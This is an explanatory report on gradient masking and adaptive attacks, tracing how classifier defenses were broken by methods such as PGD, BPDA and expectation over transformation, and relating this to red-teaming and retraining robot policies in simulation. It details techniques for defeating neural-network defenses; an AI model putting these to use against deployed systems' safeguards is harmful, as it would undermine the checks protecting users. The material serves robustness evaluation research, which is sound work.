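# Gradient masking and adaptive attacks in the testing of retrained robot policies

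## Adversarial examples, robot policies and search in simulation

Gradient masking makes some machine-learning models look more reliable in tests than they are. Testers often search for a model's errors by following its gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly. In a model with gradient masking, the gradients no longer lead to the errors, even though the errors remain. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, a test that uses knowledge of the model's defenses to get past them.

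Gradient masking and adaptive attacks were first studied in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. They matter for robotics because engineers now improve robots in a similar way, by searching a simulator for situations in which a robot's learned controller fails, retraining the controller on those failures and searching again. If the second search finds no failures, the controller may have improved, or the search may no longer be able to find the failures that remain.

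### One image

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern to it too faint for a person to see, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. (The new answer was "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), which shows the same kind of picture.) Their recipe takes one step. For each pixel, compute whether raising its value would raise the classifier's loss L, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, and then move the pixel by a fixed amount ε in the harmful direction:

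x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and f the classifier. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Such small changes matter because their effects add up across the pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

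The altered picture x′ is an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. The procedure that generates it is an attack, and a defense is any change to the model or its training meant to make attacks fail. The limit ε is the perturbation bound. Without it, the attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of a gibbon, and no one could claim that any defense works.

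The attack on the panda was white-box, meaning it used the model's weights to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but might estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images of the panda and comparing the probabilities the model returns. The attacker might also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it fools the real one too.

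The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, and the share of adversarial examples misread fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained on random noise of the same size still misread 86.2%, so the improvement came from using adversarial examples. But the 17.9% was measured against only one attack, the same one that had supplied the training examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training can beat this attack by masking gradients.

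### One robot task

A robot's policy, written π, is the learned controller that turns observations such as camera images into actions such as arm movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a recent kind of policy that also receives a written instruction. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate.

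The simulation has 25 adjustable parameters, which set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colors of the background and of reflections. A scenario, φ, is one setting of all 25. Φ is the set of scenarios in which someone claims the policy works. Ranges for the parameters are not quite enough to define Φ here, because they can put a bowl that the instruction describes as "next to the plate" at the far end of the table. Zhao and colleagues therefore run a repair program that moves the objects as little as possible to make them match the instruction again.

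A rollout is one simulated run of π in φ. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, whose notation the symbols here mostly follow, describe it as a loop. At time t the world is in some state sₜ, and the simulator renders an observation from it, oₜ = R_φ(sₜ). The policy converts the observation into an action, and the simulated physics moves the world one step forward:

sₜ₊₁ = f_φ(sₜ, π(oₜ))

After a fixed number of steps, a formula converts the whole history of states into a single score, J(π, φ). Higher scores are worse, and a score at or above a threshold J* counts as a failure.

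For the bowl, Zhao and colleagues run each scenario four times and use the share of failed rollouts as the score. They reset the score to zero if all four fail, because they want scenarios that the policy can sometimes manage and so learn from. If J* were 0.5, a scenario with two failed rollouts would count as a failure. Other scores measure how close a single rollout comes to failure, for example by the closest distance between two aircraft. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, minimize a measure of safety instead of maximizing a measure of failure, as this report does, but the problem is the same.

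Searching a simulator for a scenario in which the system violates its requirement is called falsification, and a scenario found this way is a falsified scenario. The method is older than learned robot policies. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that runs falsification tools on models of a car's transmission, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance and a pacemaker. Falsification also finds many failures in robot policies. The three policies that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 96% of trials on the default scenes, but in only 38% to 55% on held-out scenarios from the team's own search.

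Failures found in simulation can also occur on real robots. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small deformations of a plug that would make an insertion policy fail, then 3D-printed two of the deformed plugs. A real arm inserted the normal plug in 90% of trials, but succeeded in 22.5% with one printed plug and 55% with the other.

### The worst case, and what a search can show about it

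To claim that a policy is robust over Φ is to claim something about the worst scenario in Φ:

J_max(π) = max over φ in Φ of J(π, φ), and J_max(π) < J*

Research on classifiers uses the same form, but replaces the highest score over Φ with the highest loss over all images within ε of the original.

For a realistic policy nobody can compute J_max. Φ has infinitely many members, and formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, generally cannot cope with networks of millions or billions of parameters, as Corso and colleagues note. What a tester can do is try some scenarios φ₁, …, φ_N and keep the highest score, J_found. Every one of those scenarios belongs to Φ, so

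J_found ≤ J_max(π)

This holds for any search, however good, so falsification is asymmetric. If J_found reaches J*, then J_max does too, and that one scenario is enough to refute the claim of robustness. If J_found stays below J*, J_max could lie on either side of the threshold, so a failed search never proves safety.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) worked out what this means for classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Test error measured on a random sample is as likely to be too high as too low, but error measured under attack is biased downward, because a weak attack can miss real errors but can't produce false ones. They call the difference between the true worst case and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack, which in the notation for robots is J_max(π) − J_found. This difference can be very large. One defense for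 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under theirs.

Like J_max, obscurity is impossible to compute, but a second search can give a lower bound on it. Suppose one search of the bowl task returns 0.25 and another, over the same Φ, returns 0.75. The first search missed the worst case by at least 0.5, so its result was worthless as evidence of safety, even though the true maximum is still unknown.

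The reasoning above assumes exact scores. A failure rate estimated from four rollouts is noisy, and the highest of several hundred such estimates can exceed the true maximum, so a tester has to rerun an apparent failure before applying the inequality. Dawson and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by treating every random event in the environment as part of φ, which makes each rollout repeatable.

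Random testing can support a claim about the probability of failure. If failures make up a share p of the scenarios that some distribution generates, the chance that N independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)^N. Three hundred draws without a failure are thus fairly good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the share is below 1%, but they provide almost no evidence about rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure. A directed search can find such failures sooner, but its samples are not independent draws, so if it finds none, the tester cannot use the formula to bound their share.

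### Search, retrain, search again

The procedure at issue has four steps.

1. The engineers fix Φ, J, J* and a budget of rollouts, and run a search against the original policy, π₀. This is the training search. It yields a collection of falsified scenarios.
2. They retrain π₀ on those scenarios and obtain a new policy, π₁. Zhao and colleagues do it by having the policy imitate its own occasional successes in the hard scenarios; Goel and colleagues use reinforcement learning on the deformed objects together with the original one.
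3. They run a fresh search against π₁, over the same Φ and with the same score and threshold. It may use the same method as the training search or another.
4. If the fresh search finds a failure, they add it to the collection and return to step 2. If it finds none, π₁ passes.

Published studies follow this outline with varying strictness, and some replace step 3 with a test on scenarios left over from step 1. This test is weaker because, as Dawson and colleagues point out, old failures go "stale" after a repair. A policy can handle all of them and still be vulnerable to others. Their method alternates between finding failures and repairing the policy so that the collection of failures stays current. Adversarial training of classifiers does the same on a much shorter cycle, computing new adversarial examples against the current weights throughout training.

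A fresh search is a better test than a replay, but the inequality still applies. Suppose the training search found a score of 0.75 on π₀, the fresh search finds at most 0.25 on π₁, and J* is 0.5. J_max may have fallen below the threshold, or it may have hardly moved while the obscurity grew, and the 0.25 alone is not enough to tell which. Step 2 lowers the score in the scenarios that the training search found. It may lower the score elsewhere if the policy learns something general, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that. It can also change how the score varies across Φ, and therefore the information that guides a search.

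### How a search picks its next scenario

Those clues vary with the optimizer, the rule that chooses which scenario to try next. Five kinds of optimizer recur in work on robots, and all can treat the policy as a black box.

Random sampling, the usual baseline, draws scenarios from a fixed distribution without using the scores of earlier ones. Flat or misleading scores therefore do not affect which scenarios it draws.

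The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the highest-scoring fraction (the "elites"), and fits a distribution to them, from which it draws the next batch. Goel and colleagues use a related method that copies the elites and alters only a random part of each copy, so a promising deformation can be kept while the rest of the shape varies.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also samples in batches, from a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters. It moves the distribution's center toward high scores and stretches the distribution along the directions in which scores improved. Zhao and colleagues base their search on CMA-ES, using batches of eight and an added reward for scenarios unlike those already found.

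Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the scores of untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the next rollout tests a scenario that is likely to score high or whose score is very uncertain. This suits simulations that need a lot of computation, though Corso and colleagues caution that the usual model, a Gaussian process, scales badly to many parameters and many samples.

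A learned adversary is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning to make the robot's policy fail. It can choose disturbances step by step during a rollout, such as when and how hard to push the robot. Adaptive stress testing, one version of this, rewards the adversary for failures that are likely to occur in practice.

If the simulator is differentiable, a search can also use the gradient of the score with respect to the scenario, as a white-box attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Dawson and colleagues offer versions of their method with and without gradients.

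### Where the two fields match and where they differ

Most terms from the study of classifiers have a counterpart in robotics. An adaptive search, in the last row, is a new search whose designer knows how the engineers retrained the policy.

| Image classifier | Robot policy |
|---|---|
| Perturbed image x′ | Scenario φ |
| Perturbation bound ε | Scenario set Φ |
| Loss L | Score J(π, φ) |
| Attack | Search (falsification) |
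| Adversarial example | Falsified scenario |
| Adversarial training | Retraining on failures |
| Adaptive attack | Adaptive search |

The match is weakest in the second row. A small ε more or less guarantees that an altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so a correct answer exists. A scenario set, however, may include scenarios that no policy can handle, which is one reason to question whether worst-case testing suits robots at all.

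Testing a robot policy also takes more computation than testing a classifier. A query to a classifier is one pass through a network, so Carlini and colleagues can suggest trying 10,000 or more random perturbations on each image as a side check in some evaluations. A query to a robot policy is a whole rollout, with physics and rendering at every step, and a noisy score needs several rollouts. Zhao and colleagues gave each search method 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenarios at four rollouts each. Testing every combination of just two values for each of their 25 parameters would take more than 33 million scenarios. In the 2026 falsification competition, several tools had a limit of 1,500 simulations and one learned adversary had 100. Khandait and colleagues mention industrial models that need hours for a single simulation. With so few simulations, a search may find no failures only because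 it was too short.

Classifier defenses and robot retraining also have different aims. A classifier defense is meant to defeat attacks, and some defenses contain components that obstruct gradients by construction (the literature calls the result obfuscated gradients). An engineer who retrains a robot usually just wants it to do a task, such as picking up a bowl. This difference is a weak reason to expect less masking in robots, because masking does not require intent. Uesato and colleagues observe that it is easy to create a model without useful gradients by accident, and that a model may improve on the measured risk while the true risk stays the same. Retraining a robot on the output of one search creates the conditions for this even if nobody wants to fool the search.

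## Obfuscated gradients in image-classifier defenses

The one-step attack on the panda works best if the loss keeps rising in the same direction all the way to the perturbation bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not depend on that. It takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)))

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which returns any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest edge of the allowed range. The attack moves up the loss gradient, despite the word "descent" in its name. The attacker starts from the original picture or a random point within the bound, and can repeat the run from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier on each picture.

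Researchers use PGD and its relatives to measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The result is an upper limit on the true figure. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The same errors without a gradient

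PGD uses the derivatives of the loss, but a model's errors depend only on its predictions. A defense can therefore stop the attack by changing the derivatives without changing any predictions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one such case.

A classifier computes a number zᵢ (a logit) for each category i and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. With the usual loss, −log p_y, the gradient is

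∇ₓ L = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong categories.

Suppose there are two categories and the correct one leads by 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. Now multiply both logits by 100. The larger logit is still the larger one, for this picture and for every other, so every adversarial example for the old model also fools the new one. But the lead is now 200, and the wrong category's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores p_y as 1 and the other probability as 0. Both terms of the gradient are then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. (A tiny gradient would do no harm, because PGD uses only its sign.)

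Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided its logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers, PGD found many of the errors it had missed.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that a defense's design makes inevitable. The term excludes masking that a model learns in training, for instance when it is trained against a weak attack. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients and give a way around each.

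### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that is missing or wrong. The typical cause is a preprocessor g that cleans up the image x before the classifier f receives it, using an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The defended model is f(g(x)), so the gradient has to pass through g.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model as it is to compute the answer and the loss, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A good preprocessor changes an ordinary picture very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

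∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

In a one-pixel example, the pixel is x = 0.52 and the bound is ε = 0.05, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.47 to 0.57. The preprocessor rounds this value to the nearest tenth and passes the result, u, to the classifier. The classifier's loss is u², and it gives the wrong answer when u is above 0.55.

At the start, g(0.52) = 0.5 and the answer is right. The derivative of the loss with respect to x is 2 · 0.5 times the derivative of the rounding. The rounding has zero derivative here, so PGD does not change x. Estimating the gradient from queries also fails if they are close together, since 0.51 and 0.53 both round to 0.5.

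BPDA sets the derivative of the rounding to 1, so the gradient is 2 · 0.5 = 1. The attack takes a step of 0.02 in the direction of the gradient's sign, to 0.54, where the rounded value and the loss are unchanged. The approximate gradient is still 1, so the attack takes another step to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the classifier errs. The classifier would also have erred at 0.56 without the rounding, so in this part of the range the defense removed the gradient that led to the error but not the error itself.

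Thermometer encoding, a defense of this type, converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers wrote an attack for such inputs and measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by replacing the encoding's jumps from zero to one with ramps in the backward pass. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training, which is less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute the 30% result to training on the developers' attack, which was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one.

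BPDA uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. BPDA needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly inaccurate.

Gradients can shatter even when every operation has a derivative. One method for detecting adversarial examples measures the distances from a picture to its nearest neighbors in a batch of clean pictures. An attacker can differentiate those distances, but as the attack changes the picture, its nearest neighbors change too, and the direction computed for the old ones no longer applies. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reported a model that scored about 91% under attack on a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%. The model was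 entirely differentiable, so checking its code for rounding steps would not have exposed the problem.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses randomly change the image or the network each time the model runs. An attacker then computes the gradient for only one of these random changes, and a step that raises the loss under that change may lower it under the next. Because the attacker cannot know which change the model will use when it classifies the perturbed image, the perturbation must work for most of them.

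Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for one by climbing the average loss. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from K fresh draws at every step:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tₖ(x)), y)

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) state in *DIGN* that the expected squared error of this estimate is V/K, where V is the variance of single gradients around the true average gradient μ and K is the number of draws. The attacker needs this error to be small relative to the size of μ. A handful of draws is enough if the gradients mostly agree, but the attacker may need thousands if they point in nearly unrelated directions and share only a weak common component. In that case, an attack with too few draws will make the model look robust.

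Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over just ten draws at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 0%.

Another defense randomly resized each picture and padded it with zeros. Its developers attacked it by optimizing over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a search over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. They drew new patterns at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

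*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how much difference EOT's averaging can make even when a defense has no unusual components. Its random ensemble consisted of ordinary models of varying robustness, whose accuracy averaged 47% when PGD attacked them individually. The ensemble's accuracy was about 65% under PGD without EOT but fell to 42% under a stronger set of attacks, so the apparent benefit of combining the models was an artifact of the test.

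### Vanishing and exploding gradients

When a defense runs a long computation before it classifies an image, the gradient passes back through every stage, and each stage multiplies it by some factor. A hundred stages that all halve the gradient, or all double it, change its size by a factor of about 10³⁰, and numerical errors can then swamp it.

Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. Given an input x, the defense looks for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead of x. This is meant to remove the adversarial pattern, since G should produce only normal pictures. Finding z takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points, and an attacker who wants the gradient with respect to x has to differentiate through all of those steps.

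Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching over a different variable. Let g be the cleaning procedure. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the gradient with respect to z does not involve g at all. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues minimized

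‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a picture close to x that the generator can produce and that the classifier gets wrong. They found such pictures for every input they tried, with an average distortion less than one and a half times what the undefended classifier required.

This attack defeats Defense-GAN as designed, with a perfect search for the closest G(z). The actual program searches imperfectly and shifts the adversarial pictures away from where the attacker put them, so the attack failed on it. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy to 55%. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, a defense that replaces the input with a more probable picture nearby. The right counter-attack therefore depends on what blocks the gradient, and a long loop can be treated like a rounding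 step if its output is roughly the same picture as its input.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Most of the examples come from a case study by Athalye and colleagues of the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, while staying within the limits that each defense's developers had set for attackers.

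| Defense | Gradient problem | Test data | Bound | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005* | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbor detection | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
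| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.005* | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

\* A limit on the root-mean-square change over all pixels. The other bounds limit the change to each pixel.

Three of the defenses (thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend) were also proposed in combination with adversarial training. For these three, the table gives the accuracy of the defense alone. The developers of the nearest-neighbor method told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. Existing techniques were also enough to break it. Adversarial examples that the underlying classifier misclassified with high confidence evaded the detector, even though the attack was not designed to evade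 it.

Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which generates its training examples with PGD, performed best on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy under attack below the figure its developers had reported. That accuracy was 47%, well below the 80% first measured for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, so a ranking by published results would have placed the weaker defense first. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, still lists the model from Madry and colleagues' paper at 44.04%.

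The study became a model for later ones, including one in 2020 that broke thirteen more defenses.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspect the gradients.

1. A one-step attack finds more errors than an iterative attack. With the same information and many more steps, PGD should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
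2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can, so access to the gradients should never hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its developers' own results: their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples copied over from a different model left 67%.
3. An attack without a bound falls short of 100% success. If the attacker can change every pixel to any value, all the test pictures can be made identical, and no classifier can then label them all correctly. Yet *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, ran an iterative attack at the maximum bound of 255/255 and still measured 16% accuracy on one of its networks.
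4. Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack missed. In a space of thousands of pixels, even 100,000 random points within the bound cover very little, and a search with a useful direction should get to an error first.
5. A larger bound does not produce more errors. Every picture allowed under the small bound is allowed under the large one too, so the true number of errors can't fall, and a much larger bound should add many. A flat curve means the attack is making no use of the extra room.

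Any of these signs shows that an attack is weaker than it should be, but the cause could be masking, a poor step size or a bug. The absence of these signs does not show that the attack is strong, because an attack can miss most of a model's errors and still do better than a one-step attack, a black-box attack and random sampling, and improve steadily as the bound grows. Athalye and colleagues said that the signs might not cover every case.

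### A defense that passed all five

Developers of randomized defenses still began to conclude that their model's robustness was real if it showed none of the signs on the list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented parametric noise injection as a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during adversarial training how strong the noise should be. Its developers had checked for the five signs and found none.

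Popovic and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 100 ImageNet categories with and without the noise. Under PGD with a bound of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the version with noise in each layer's weights kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made it less robust than the plain network. All ten networks they tested, covering five variants of the noise at two bounds, followed the same pattern against PGD. So did a transformer (a different type of network) trained on all 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 27.24% without noise, 31.07% with noise, and 25.90% with noise once the attack averaged over draws.

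Their results also suggest why the list failed. Against the noisy ResNet-50 at the larger bound, a one-step attack left accuracy at 71.24%, so PGD was still clearly stronger and the first sign did not appear. The noise had weakened both attacks without changing which was stronger. Four of the five signs depend on comparing one attack with another, and a defense that somewhat weakens every attack can pass all of these comparisons.

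Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' check of the five signs and did not repeat it on their own networks. Adversarial training had also given the noisy network real robustness, and only the improvement credited to the noise disappeared. Still, one counterexample refutes the claim that a model without the signs has no obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but concede that even this may not catch everything.

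### Standard attacks and what they miss

Another response was to standardize the attack. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are multiplied by a constant, which deals with the rescaling problem. The third is a white-box attack of a different design, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had measured in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was over ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses.

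However, a fixed package of attacks cannot anticipate every design. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, draws predictions from several of the network's layers, and combines them with a sorting rule. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" also produced something that looked like a cat, which many people would take as proof that the gradients were sound.

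They were not. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the randomness fixed. They improved their attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adversarial examples from a copy with a plain average in place of the sorting rule | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
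| The same, with more draws, more steps and another loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The biggest drops came from knowing which component to remove and from using enough computation, up to 100 draws at each step. The copy used the plain average in both the forward and backward passes. This approach had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues in 2018, so there is no fixed rule for whether to use the average in both passes.

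The first version of this evaluation made the defense look even weaker than it was, because a bug let the perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted bound. The developer of the defense found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images and check them against the bound with a separate program, since a successful attack is conclusive only if someone has confirmed that it stayed within the bound.

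### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack and also records the lowest accuracy that any other attack has reached. By that measure, the best CIFAR-10 model under the standard bound, which dates from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.68%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. They averaged 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% on unaltered pictures for the best ordinary classifier.

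The gain of nearly 30 points since Madry and colleagues' model came largely from scaling up adversarial training. The top model is a very large network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic pictures to the training data. Further scaling may not close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robust accuracy is projected to level off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fool people. Even within a small perturbation bound, then, the original label may no longer be correct.

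Components added to a trained model have a worse record. MeanSparse modifies the top model after training, and the result scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel still cites as the highest robustness in the field. Under BPDA it scores 73.10%, slightly below the same model without MeanSparse. Another entry puts a block based on differential equations on top of an earlier model. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% against adversarial examples made on the earlier model, which itself scores 66.56%. Under the stronger attacks, both additions slightly reduced robustness, as the injected noise did.

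DIGN, which Ye and colleagues published in November 2026, is the latest challenge to these numbers. They froze a small adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 47% and inserted small units trained to handle random noise in the image, which is followed by a smoothing filter. They report a robust accuracy of 76.11% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness. This is higher than the top result on RobustBench, and the model is far smaller.

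DIGN has the features that make a random defense hard to measure. Ye and colleagues computed gradients for the same picture under different noise and found them almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.001. The average was 0.43 with noise but no trained units. If the gradients are of similar length, a cosine of 0.001 means that V is about a thousand times the squared length of μ. By the V/K formula, an estimate from 30 draws would then have an error more than 30 times the squared length of μ, and reducing the error to a tenth of that squared length would take around 10,000 draws. This calculation applies to the model without its filter, whose accuracy kept falling as the attack used more draws, from 74.90% with 5 per step to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30.

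With the filter, accuracy fell by less than one point over the same range, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stability. It could equally mean that the filter makes the gradient harder to use. They ran two attacks that avoid part of this problem. One turned the noise off during the search and skipped the filter when computing gradients, and the other used no gradients. Both left accuracy at about 76%. A weak common gradient also limits the damage any one small perturbation can do across all the noise, so some of the improvement may be real. But the first attack took only 20 steps, while Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of steps, with up to 100 draws per step, to break their random defense. Until an attack on that scale fails against DIGN, 73.71% is the better figure for what classifiers can do.

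## Retraining on found failures and the tests that follow

Adversarial training, the most successful of the classifier defenses, is also the closest to retraining a robot policy on failures. It works only if the attacks are strong and target the current version of the model. When developers trained classifiers on weak attacks, the classifiers learned to mask gradients, though they were not designed to.

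### Fixed and renewed attacks

A developer could attack a finished classifier once, save the adversarial examples and train on them. If δᵢ is the perturbation that fooled the old network on picture xᵢ, training looks for weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The perturbations δᵢ never change. The new network can learn to classify all n altered pictures correctly, and an attacker can then use its gradients to compute new perturbations that fool it. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training puts the attack inside the objective instead:

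min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker solves for the inner maximum, and the developer solves for the outer minimum. At each training step, the developer draws a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current weights and updates the weights on the result. PGD approximates the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly. A weaker attack changes the objective, because training then lowers the loss only at the points this attack reaches.

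For a robot policy, the two versions are

min over π of (1/n) Σ J(π, φᵢ), with a fixed list of falsified scenarios φᵢ

min over π of max over φ in Φ of J(π, φ)

Rollouts take so much time and compute that searching for new failure scenarios at every training step is rarely practical. Engineers instead run one or a few rounds of search, and within each round the policy trains on failures of an earlier version of itself.

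### How a classifier learns to mask its gradients

Developers have often trained on the one-step attack because it takes little computation. Madry and colleagues tried this with a large network on CIFAR-10. The trained network correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered pictures, 95.1% of pictures altered by the one-step attack and 0.0% of those altered by PGD.

It is odd for a network to do better under attack than without one. One explanation is that the attack computes its pattern from the correct label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern.

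A network can also learn to bend its loss around each picture. Suppose the attacker can change a picture along a single direction, by an amount d between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 + d, and the classifier errs when the loss exceeds 1.5. The slope at d = 0 is positive, so the one-step attack moves to d = 1, where the loss is 2. Training could remove this error by lowering the loss at d = 1, but it could also add a ripple:

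L(d) = 1 + d − 0.1 · sin(20d)

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, but it changes the slope at d = 0 from 1 to −1. The attack now moves to d = −1, where the loss is 0.09, and the training procedure counts the picture as solved, even though the loss at d = 1 is still 1.91. A random shift of up to 0.15 before computing the slope would point the attack toward d = 1 about two times in three.

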